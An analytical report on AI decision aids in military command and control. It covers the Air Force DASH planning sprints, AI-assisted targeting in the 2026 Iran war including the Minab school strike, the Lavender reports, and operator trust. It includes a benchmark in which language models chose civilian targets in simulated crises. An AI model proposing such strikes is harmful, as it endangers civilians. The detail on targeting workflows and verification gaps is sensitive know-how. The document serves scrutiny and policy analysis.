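In 2025 the US Air Force began testing AI tools with battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct its aircraft during a fight. It calls the trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Unlike the respondents in the aircraft surveys, the battle managers did simulated versions of their own job. But the trials tested planning, where an error meant a recommendation that would not work, so they provide little direct evidence about false engagements or missed threats.

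### How the sprints work

Each sprint lasts about two weeks. The Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, a squadron that tests command and control (C2) technology, hosts software teams at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Most of the teams come from companies the Air Force has not named. They build a tool for one kind of decision and revise it as battle managers give feedback. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the Air Force has divided the whole C2 process into 52 such kinds of decision.

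In the first sprint, in April 2025, five teams built tools that recommended what to do about a particular unit, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). In July, seven teams built tools to choose the best available weapon system for destroying a given target.

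The third sprint, in September, required a course of action (COA), a proposed plan that sets out which forces do what, when and by which route. British personnel also took part. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

The Air Force's public affairs staff published the main results. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* covers the second sprint, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* covers the third.

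| Sprint | Speed and volume | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Decisions seven times faster with the tools, and three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| July 2025 | Recommendations in under ten seconds, and 30 times more options than human-only teams | On par with people; about 70% valid for one company's tool |
| September 2025 | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% viable and tactically valid for the best tool, 48% for people |

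In the first two sprints, AI produced far more recommendations but did not clearly lower the error rate. At the same error rate, a crew that used to make nine sound recommendations and one bad one might now get 27 sound and three bad, which is an improvement only if someone finds the bad ones.

In the first sprint, crews did the scenario without AI before doing it with AI, so some of the gain may have come from practice, although practice alone is unlikely to make a crew seven times faster. The TADMUS researchers avoided this problem by varying the order.

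The speed figures for the second sprint vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that leads the sprints, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on that team, said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. By his figures, the software responded 120 times faster, or 400 times faster per plan. The two officers were probably measuring different things, but outsiders cannot check because the Air Force has not published the data.

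### The errors in the second sprint

Claude gave his figures to reporters in September 2025, and added that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). His example, quoted in full in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An operator could easily approve such a plan, because the aircraft, weapon and target might all look right.

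Claude was describing the second sprint, so his remarks do not contradict the 97% figure, which came from the third. The third sprint was already under way when he spoke, and he had attended its opening the week before. His remarks are also consistent with the official account of the second sprint, since 70% validity means that 30% of recommendations were wrong. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks, and expected developers to correct such errors in a longer project.

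The simulation in the third sprint could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. A tool could have scored well without learning to match sensors to cloud conditions, so the sprint did not establish that the tools had learned to do this.

Ohlund also said his team observed no hallucinations, which are incorrect or irrelevant outputs that a model presents as sound. A plan that overlooks the clouds may contain no invented facts, so checking for them would not reveal the error.

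### Joining the tools together in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), which linked three tools. The first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the capabilities suited to each action, and the third added the supporting forces needed to make a plan. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes an "orchestrator", software that let tools from different companies exchange data.

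One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could complete five or six with the tool. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, published in July, that the data analysis was still going on. He reported faster decisions but gave no figure for the share of valid plans.

That figure matters more when tools work in a chain. If three tools are each right 97% of the time, and their errors are independent and not corrected by later steps, 91% of the final plans will be sound. Breaking Defense reports that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Under the same assumptions, 13 steps would leave 67% of plans sound. People could review the output between steps, but each review would take up some of the time the tools had saved.

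The next sprint took place in July 2026, and the Air Force reported it in September. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, a Space Force officer led the crew, and the scenarios included real-time changes to the rules of engagement. Software measured performance during each run, so developers and operators could immediately compare runs with and without the new tools. The article gives no accuracy figures.

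Ohlund said the sprints were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more like war but harder to score. If experienced officers disagree about whether a plan is sound, a single percentage depends on which officer did the scoring. The Air Force would need several judges for each plan and would have to report how often they disagreed.

### What the 97% and 48% compare

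Of these trials, only the third sprint has a published result in which AI made clearly fewer errors than people. The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% appears to cover all the human plans. Picking the best tool after the test exaggerates its ability, because some tools do well by luck. If seven tools each produced sound plans 80% of the time, and judges scored 20 plans from each, the best tool would score about 91% on average.

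However, luck cannot explain the whole gap. A score that rounds to 97% requires at least 29 plans, and one that rounds to 48% requires at least 21. Even with samples that small, equally good planners would almost never score so differently by chance, provided the plans were independent. So the best tool probably outperformed these people on these problems, though not necessarily by 49 percentage points. Comparing the people with the average of all seven teams' tools would be fairer.

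Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the sprint deliberately took human operators outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems involving several services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations of the systems and data they knew.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's aims and spreadsheets of weapon performance. The people often forgot or misremembered its contents. The company behind the best tool had converted all the spreadsheets and text into a consistent form beforehand. A staff at war would have to do the same with reports that are late, incomplete or contradictory. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that even in the second sprint, the tools sometimes gave inaccurate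 results or failed to recognise a message.

The result counts against the view that people always cope better with unfamiliar problems. The problems were new to the operators, but the briefing listed the forces, the weapons and their chances of success. The software had to combine known facts in new ways. It did not have to notice that an important fact was missing or out of date. The sprint is therefore good evidence that software can apply a long briefing faster and more completely than people under stress, but weak evidence about distribution shift or events nobody anticipated.

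If people mainly failed because they forgot weapon ranges and success rates, a searchable display of those figures might have prevented many of their errors at lower cost than an AI planner. The Air Force could test this by giving one group such a display, another the AI planner and a third neither.

The Air Force, which is developing the network these tools are meant for, also judged whether the plans were valid. The published accounts do not explain the scoring rules or indicate whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The rules could make a large difference, because one judge might count a plan that needs a small correction as valid and another might not. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

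The 97% figure also doesn't measure what happens after a crew edits the plans. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams would outperform any person or machine working alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the two alone, although they did better at creating content, which is part of planning.

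If a tool's plans are sound 97% of the time, a crew's edits would lower the share of sound plans unless the crew were more than 32 times as likely to repair a bad plan as to spoil a good one. That is a demanding standard for people whose own plans were sound 48% of the time. Scoring the same plans before and after editing would show whether crews can meet it.

None of the published accounts describes a live opponent trying to defeat the tools. An enemy who worked out how the software ranked its options could prepare for the ones it usually put first. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Eliahu Niewood, the department's director of studies and analysis, said in November that the service doesn't really know how to include the fog of war in its wargames.

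Niewood plans to use AI for both sides in future games. An AI opponent could react to each plan and play many more games than people have time for. But if the same tools run both sides, the opponent may miss the same things as the planner. A plan that overlooks an unusual form of attack could then win every simulated battle because the simulated enemy never uses it. Niewood warned that adversaries may think differently, so some games would still need human opponents.

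### Checking thousands of options

In the second sprint, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent a minute on each option would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output. In an hour, that person could check 60 options, or about three of the roughly 300 for each problem, and the software's ranking would determine which three. The person would still make the formal decision, but without seeing about 99% of the options.

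Checking also removes much of the software's speed advantage. By Claude's figures, the software writes ten plans in eight seconds, but checking them at a minute each adds ten minutes. If people check their own plans as they write them, the software's advantage per plan falls from 400-fold to about fivefold. This is close to the MASH captain's estimate of five or six taskings in the time of one, although he did not say how long his team spent checking.

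Supporters can reply that nobody needs to read all 300 options. Ohlund said the tools ranked them by the commander's intent and the changing situation, and battle managers told DefenseScoop that the software often provided reasons. Even if only 70% of the options were valid and the ranking were no better than chance, the top three would include at least one valid option 97% of the time, if errors were independent. Simple automatic checks could also remove bad options before anyone saw them, for example by rejecting every infrared weapon when cloud would block its view. That check would not depend on an operator remembering the weather.

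This reply is convincing for faults that developers know about but weaker for faults they don't know about, because errors within one tool are often related. A tool that ignores cloud cover may ignore it in all of its top three plans. An automatic check may use the same outdated weather report as the planner and approve the same mistake.

A further problem is that ranking many options favours plans the software has overrated. If the errors in the software's scores vary as much as the plans' real merits, and both are independent and normally distributed, then on average half of the top plan's apparent advantage over a typical plan is error. Generating more options can still produce a better plan, but the winning score becomes less believable.

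In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's C2 programmes, recommends making checking easier by starting with narrow uses in which people have a good sense of what the answer should look like. That would have helped with the infrared weapon, since battle managers consider the weather when they choose weapons themselves.

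However, the benefit that battle managers described in the second sprint came from broader uses. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would normally think of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed to investigate something, but a satellite might be a better choice because it put no crew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He is therefore least able to check the suggestions that add most to what he knows. Putting Space Force personnel in the crews, as the Air Force did in 2026, should help them check suggestions about satellites, but a crew cannot include a specialist in everything the software might suggest.

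Crews could also check a random sample of low-ranked options after an exercise, when they have more time. If the sample often contained better plans than the top-ranked ones, developers would know that the ranking was at fault.

### Risks that a viability score may omit

A plan that is quick to produce and tactically sound can still be illegal. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) built a benchmark for this kind of risk in language models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 made the decisions in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. Drinkall counted how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets (those with both civilian and military uses) and scored how much civilian harm each model tolerated.

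All three models chose some civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A sprint in which crews solve separate problems for an hour might not reveal such an increase.

These results do not show that the DASH tools would propose unlawful strikes. Drinkall tested three general-purpose models, none adapted for military planning, and warns that the results do not predict how adapted systems would behave. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The study compared them only with one another, not with human planners, who might also have accepted more harm as a crisis got worse.

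The tools in the first sprint had to consider which actions were permissible as well as possible, and DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the factors that battle managers weigh when they choose a weapon. But the published results do not show how the judges treated civilian harm when they scored plans as viable and tactically valid. If the judges scored only range, fuel, timing and the chance of destroying the target, two tools could both reach 97% while one endangered far more civilians.

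The software's ranking can also hide plans that would achieve the aim with little risk to civilians. There may be several among 300 options, but a crew that reads three will see them only if the software puts them near the top. Military lawyers could score the top-ranked plans separately from the tactical judges, without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote each one.

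## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, had prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled software. Unlike the Air Force's trials, where a bad plan only lowered a score, the war offers evidence about decision aids in real use. However, the Pentagon has not published its investigation, and much of the public account comes from anonymous officials.

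### What Maven does and where people decide

Project Maven began in the 2010s as a way to help analysts search huge amounts of video. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees objected, and Palantir took it over. The current system mainly generates targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage after a strike. It generates targets by comparing public information with classified data, such as Defense Intelligence Agency databases.

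Reports disagree about the role of Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps Maven's other components work together and does not recommend targets directly. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Some reporters may have attributed all of Maven's output to Claude, its best-known component.

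Defense One also sets out the planning process around Maven:

1. A commander asks for options in a particular scenario.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools.
3. A specialist matches targets with available weapons.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of different strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
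6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for units.

Maven can speed up several of these steps, but Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate.

An error in the second step is hard to correct later. If a school is misidentified as a naval facility, a lawyer will assess the consequences of hitting a naval facility, and a weapons specialist will choose a missile that can destroy one. Both can do their jobs well without noticing the error.

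### How a school stayed on the target list

The Minab school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a building that had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes a commercial image from 2018 that shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

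The military's record still classified the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes, but in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. The Decoder reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

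The New York Times reported that the military used seven-year-old imagery. That would date it to about 2019, a year after the commercial image with the play markings. If both dates are right, the military's image may also have shown a school, so its age may not fully explain the mistake. Analysts may have read the image with the label "naval facility" already in mind, or nobody may have looked at it closely.

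The site was entered into Maven under its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day. It then passed through the usual human reviews. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, writes that confidence in the military classification stayed high at each stage. It is still unclear whether Centcom ordered the optional vetting, but a former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

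Reviews that all start from the same record add little protection against errors in that record. The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams might have provided a more independent check, because their work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of targets. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams and that Centcom's had shrunk from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Nobody knows whether one would have raised doubts about this building.

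Counts of the dead vary:

- The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.
- Livingstone cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12.
- ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives more than 165.
- Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives at least 175.
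- ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives 168 students and 14 teachers, or 182 in all.

Because 168 is also Livingstone's minimum for everyone killed, ARY News may have mistaken a total for the number of students.

### The unpublished investigation

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible for the school strike in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The full investigation began that month, and by September officials were saying it had been nearly complete for several months.

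In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the US elections. A Pentagon official responded that the investigation was still going on. The House and Senate had each drafted language for the annual defence bill that would force disclosure, but as of 17 November Congress still had to negotiate and pass the bill (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). No outlet appears to have reported a release by early December.

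Some of the evidence is independent of the Pentagon. Anyone can examine the commercial satellite images, and weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, saying it had achieved nothing for human rights.

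The accounts of the 2019 note, the missing civilian harm review and the staff's reliance on Maven all come from unnamed officials. People involved in an investigation are well placed to know such things, but they may want to shift blame to another office. Until the Pentagon publishes the report, outsiders cannot check how much weight investigators gave to each cause.

### Bad data, too much reliance on AI, or bad institutions

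*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who compile target lists. These sources said the base was a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select in advance, whereas military AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that an AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than a human-led system.

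Six months later, officials told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes, along with gaps in the intelligence, a rushed timetable and the staff cuts. Some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

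These accounts can be reconciled. Some people wrote the wrong record and failed to correct it, and others may have skipped a check because they thought the software had done it. Palantir's defence supports the officials' account in one respect. If Maven was never meant to check the intelligence, anyone who relied on it to do so had no check at all. Gettysburg's crew made a similar error when they assumed their IFF was working. Centcom's staff may likewise have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound.

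Crootof, a law professor, blames a deeply flawed institutional process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out. The Trump administration later scrapped the policies and the posts. Crootof also cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

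Her argument helps to explain why nobody caught the data error, but it does less to show that the old safeguards would have caught it. The two earlier strikes she compares with Minab, in 2015 and 2021, happened before the safeguards existed, so they show only that American forces misidentified targets without them. She also wrote in April, five months before officials described their findings.

Centcom might have hit the school even without Maven. The Guard's naval division was high on its list, and a staff working by hand from the same database would have found the same wrong classification. But a slower staff might have checked more carefully, or prepared fewer targets and left this one for later. The available evidence therefore weakly supports the claim that AI caused the error, and much more strongly supports the claim that AI-assisted planning did not remove it.

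### Could software have caught the error?

Software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel already existed. According to Albergotti's sources, human reviewers normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and request such a comparison if they notice an anomaly. The software therefore helps only after a reviewer notices something wrong. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab.

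The result also depends on which earlier image the software uses. The new walls and entrances were finished by about 2017, so comparing a 2026 image with one from 2019 would have shown the school in both and raised no alarm. The software would have needed an image from before the wall was built, ideally the one analysts had used to classify the site as military. A system could select that image automatically, but only if the database recorded which one the analysts had used.

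Public records were another possible check. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps. This would produce false alarms, but perhaps few enough for analysts to review. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 targets are wrongly classified, and the check flags 80% of these and 5% of the rest, or about 58 targets. At half an hour per target, ten analysts could examine them in about three hours and find eight of the ten mistakes.

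An enemy who knew about the check could register a fake school at a missile depot, so a match should lead to a closer look instead of automatically removing the target. The lack of a match is only weak evidence that a site is not a school, because many real schools may not appear in any listing the software can read.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that software could have run a useful check before February, but outsiders cannot tell how useful without knowing how many anomalies the functions missed or wrongly flagged.

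The simplest remedy would not have needed AI. A link between the analyst's tool and the target database could have shown every reviewer the 2019 note. So could a rule that no target goes forward unless someone has confirmed its classification within a set period, such as the past year, though that rule would need enough staff to carry it out. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. But he also described targeting as a profession that had withered over two decades, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

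### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This strike rate does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because Centcom had built up its target lists over many years and several people can review different targets at the same time.

The strike rate reveals little about how much time reviewers had for each target. In a hypothetical case, 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day for three days before the war would have about 43 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while five reviewers would have about 11. The actual number of reviewers is not public. The New Indian Express reports only that they had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

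The often repeated claim that Maven cut hours of work to minutes refers, in the Los Angeles Times, to preparing lists of proposed targets, including how each target fits the operation's aims. The time saved could make targeting safer if staff spent it verifying the targets. But the officials' account suggests that at Centcom, the order for an overwhelming first attack shortened the whole timetable instead.

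### Time pressure from the enemy and from above

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Scarcity is inherent when the situation sets the deadline, as when a nuclear missile will land less than 30 minutes after launch. It is induced when a force's own hierarchy expects people to keep up with the software. The crews in the air defence cases believed they faced inherent scarcity.

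Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI saves much time even then, because checking its output can use up the minutes gained, as with the Air Force's planning tools. Even a rare false alarm could start a nuclear war, so someone must verify each alert, which takes longer if nobody can tell how the software produced it. The argument is theoretical. People would also need to verify alerts from an older system, so only the extra checking time counts against AI.

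The United States created most of the time pressure before the Minab strike, since it chose when to attack. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which was a military reason to hit missile launchers and command posts early. It was a weaker reason to hit every fixed building on the first day, although boats or troops based there might leave after the first strikes.

A commander can order a slower pace when the time pressure comes from the command's own decisions. Centcom could have sorted its targets by urgency and by the age of the intelligence, then postponed those that were neither urgent nor recently checked. A ship's captain cannot postpone the response to an incoming missile, so evidence that crews need automation to survive such attacks is a poor argument for rushing the review of a building that has stood in the same place for years.

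### What sources said about Lavender

Amoroso and colleagues' example of induced pressure is Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. They rely on reports by the linked magazines +972 and Local Call about AI systems including Lavender, which marked individuals as suspected militants, and Habsora, also called the Gospel. According to an unnamed Israeli source, automation raised the targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, about a 730-fold increase. Another quoted remark was that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

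One Lavender user recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was male. Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none. A reviewer who checked only a target's sex could have caught only the errors in which the person marked was a woman.

More careful checking would not have needed a large staff. At 100 targets a day, reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 17 hours, or roughly two people's shifts. Ten minutes may be far too short to establish who someone is, but a 20-second review would have been a choice about staffing and priorities as well as a result of the software's speed.

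These reports are still disputed. They depend on anonymous sources, and Kahn and colleagues thought the early accounts of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Amoroso and colleagues call the use of the systems "alleged", yet they conclude from it that Israel broke the law of armed conflict, so their conclusion depends on whether the reports are accurate. The chapter also does not give the error rate of the analysts who previously selected targets, so there is no baseline for the 10% figure.

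Amoroso and colleagues also describe an incentive that could exist in any targeting office. An operator who wrongly overrules the software may take the blame personally, while one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Even an operator who distrusts the software therefore has a reason to approve its targets. The Israeli survey experiments that found algorithm aversion could not easily reproduce this incentive, so they do not settle what happened in Gaza.

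### The triage trap

Even a reviewer with enough time can judge only the options on the screen. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses the title phrase for a situation in which AI-enabled procedures determine which options reach a commander. In his example, the software highlights a single building when aircraft have only minutes of fuel left.

He separates this from automation bias, in which a commander sees, for example, five possible buildings and wrongly picks the one the software recommends, giving its advice too much weight. If the commander sees only one building, they can approve or refuse it but have nothing to compare it with. Training people to be more sceptical may help with automation bias, but it will do much less for a commander who does not know what is missing.

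Commanders have always depended on staff to narrow their options, and some filtering is unavoidable because nobody could consider a thousand targets one by one. Talbert accepts that this practice is old and argues that AI makes it faster. His evidence is mostly anecdotal. In one exercise, software monitoring hotel cameras lost its target, a man who left by a side door with his head lowered and in a simple disguise, and moved that camera's feed down the list. An analyst found him only by rewinding the saved video after another sensor suggested he had gone.

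Minab only partly fits the triage trap. The possibility that the building was a school was lost before the final reviewers saw the target, but according to the reports, this happened because of unconnected databases rather than Maven's ranking. A staff working entirely on paper could lose a note in the same way.

This affects which of Talbert's remedies might have helped. He wants the person who authorises a strike to write one sentence on why the target qualifies, but at Minab that person could have confidently written "Revolutionary Guard naval facility". He also proposes hiding the software's confidence score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, but here the reviewers were already confident. His demand that systems show competing hypotheses is more promising, if the system has access to the evidence for them. Showing the date and source of the classification beside the target would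 at least have let reviewers see how old their information was.

Talbert would relax these safeguards in missile defence, where a few seconds can decide whether a ship survives, but keep them for planned strikes. This division closely matches the distinction between imposed and self-created time pressure.

### Aircraft that AI may have saved

The strongest claim that AI brought a benefit in the Iran war concerns warnings to aircraft. On the first day of the operation, which the United States called Epic Fury, a small team began using AI to convert top secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and send it to cockpits and drone control stations. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, described the tool to the Senate Armed Services Committee in May (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

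Conley said this took two to three seconds, compared with 20 to 30 minutes when people did it. An aircraft flying at 200 knots covers 67 to 100 nautical miles in 20 to 30 minutes, so under the old procedure a warning could arrive after the aircraft had flown into range of a missile battery. Conley told the senators his command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days.

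The claim is plausible, partly because the tool gives crews evidence they would otherwise lack and leaves them to decide where to fly. This kind of help also worked best in the laboratory and might have prevented several of the air defence accidents. A missed warning might lead to the loss of an aircraft, which is worse than the detour a false one might cause. But people now supervise the process instead of handling each message, so an error in the automatic conversion could remove a detail the crew needed or release something secret before anyone noticed.

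Conley did not say how many aircraft were saved or how his command counted them. An aircraft that changed course after a warning might have been safe anyway, because the battery might not have fired or might have missed. Seck notes that Iranian fire had brought down two American aircraft over Iran by then, an F-15E and an A-10. Nobody can calculate how many more would have been lost without the warnings unless they know how many flights came near a working battery, both with and without warnings. The data also matter because Conley was describing his own command's work to a committee that oversees it.

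Cooper's claim that Maven lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds is only about speed. Albergotti goes further and compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, although a single crash can turn the public against them. Researchers can calculate a crash rate for cars by dividing crashes by miles driven, but armed forces have published nothing similar for targeting.

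### Why there is no error rate

Dividing one school by 1,000 targets does not give a reliable error rate of 0.1% for Maven, because other mistakes may have gone unreported. The Minab strike became known because so many children died and the building was easy to recognise, but an empty warehouse wrongly listed as an arms depot might never attract a reporter. The UN mission also found reasonable grounds for a war crime in a second American strike that day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, although the published summaries do not show whether that involved a mistaken target. The 0.1% figure also leaves out missed threats, such as a real missile site that the software ranked too low for anyone to strike.

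To tell whether AI had helped, researchers would need to compare an error rate for the first day with the rate for similar targets chosen without AI. Both rates could be very low. If they were 0.1% and 0.2%, researchers would need about 23,500 targets chosen by each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Decoder cites a report of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days of the war, and all of them came from one campaign with one database.

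Centcom could learn more from a peacetime test. It could assemble old target files, including a few hundred for sites that analysts know have changed use, and give the same files to teams with and without Maven under both long and short deadlines. With that many known errors, the test would quickly show any large difference in how many each team caught, as well as how many genuine military targets each team wrongly rejected.

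## What mutual trust between operators and AI would require

Some of Centcom's staff reportedly depended on Maven to flag stale intelligence without knowing whether that was its job.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), a research review, Lee and See quote a widely used definition of trust: one party expects another to do something important and accepts being vulnerable to its actions, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and an operator can have one without the other. For example, an officer may trust an aid but have no time to set it up. The rate at which survey respondents switch to an AI's answer therefore measures reliance and is only indirect evidence of trust.

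Trust is mutual when the operator relies on the machine in the cases where it is reliable, and the machine accurately estimates when to rely on the operator. Balis and O'Neill (2022) wrote in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, that trust still appeared to run one way, from people to AI.

### Knowing when the aid is wrong

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Suppose an aid labels 90 tracks in 100 correctly, an operator working alone labels 80 correctly, and their errors are independent. Following the aid every time gives 90 right answers. Overriding it at random in a fifth of cases gives 88, because the operator gets 16 of those 20 right and the aid would have got 18. An operator who always chose correctly between the two answers would get 98, since both are wrong on only two tracks in 100.

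Knowing that the aid is right 90% of the time produces none of that gain, because an operator who knows only this should follow the aid every time. The other eight right answers come from recognising which labels are wrong.

The gain shrinks if the operator and the aid tend to make the same errors. If both are wrong on six tracks instead of two, choosing perfectly between them gives 94 correct. If the operator is wrong about every track that the aid gets wrong, it gives 90, the same as always following the aid. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an American expert committee, similarly says that calibration does not matter if the two performance profiles are highly correlated.

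An operator who cannot spot the aid's individual errors can still gain by knowing the conditions in which it does badly. Suppose the aid is right on 97% of tracks in clear conditions and 62% under jamming, and a fifth of tracks arrive under jamming. Its overall accuracy is 90%. An operator who is right 80% of the time in both conditions, and who follows the aid except under jamming, would be right on almost 94% of tracks.

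Lee and See use "specificity" for trust that varies with the function or the moment. Some experiments suggest that people do trust this selectively. In studies Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports a similar result for fighter pilots, whose bad experience with one drone did not worsen their view of the others. The researcher Joseph Lyons cautioned that this was one study and needed repeating. Judging each drone separately is also not always right, because if all the drones run the same software, a fault in one is evidence that the others may share it.

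### What the operator needs to know

The jamming example assumes that someone has recorded the aid's results separately for each condition. Dividing the records this way soon leaves few cases for each one. With 20 jammed tracks, a measured accuracy of 62% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so a crew could not be sure that the aid was worse than its own operator. A navy would have to pool records from many ships and add cases from exercises.

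Lee and See recommend showing operators how the aid's past performance depends on the situation, how the aid reaches its results and what its designers built it to do. Designers can easily leave out that last item because it seems obvious to them.

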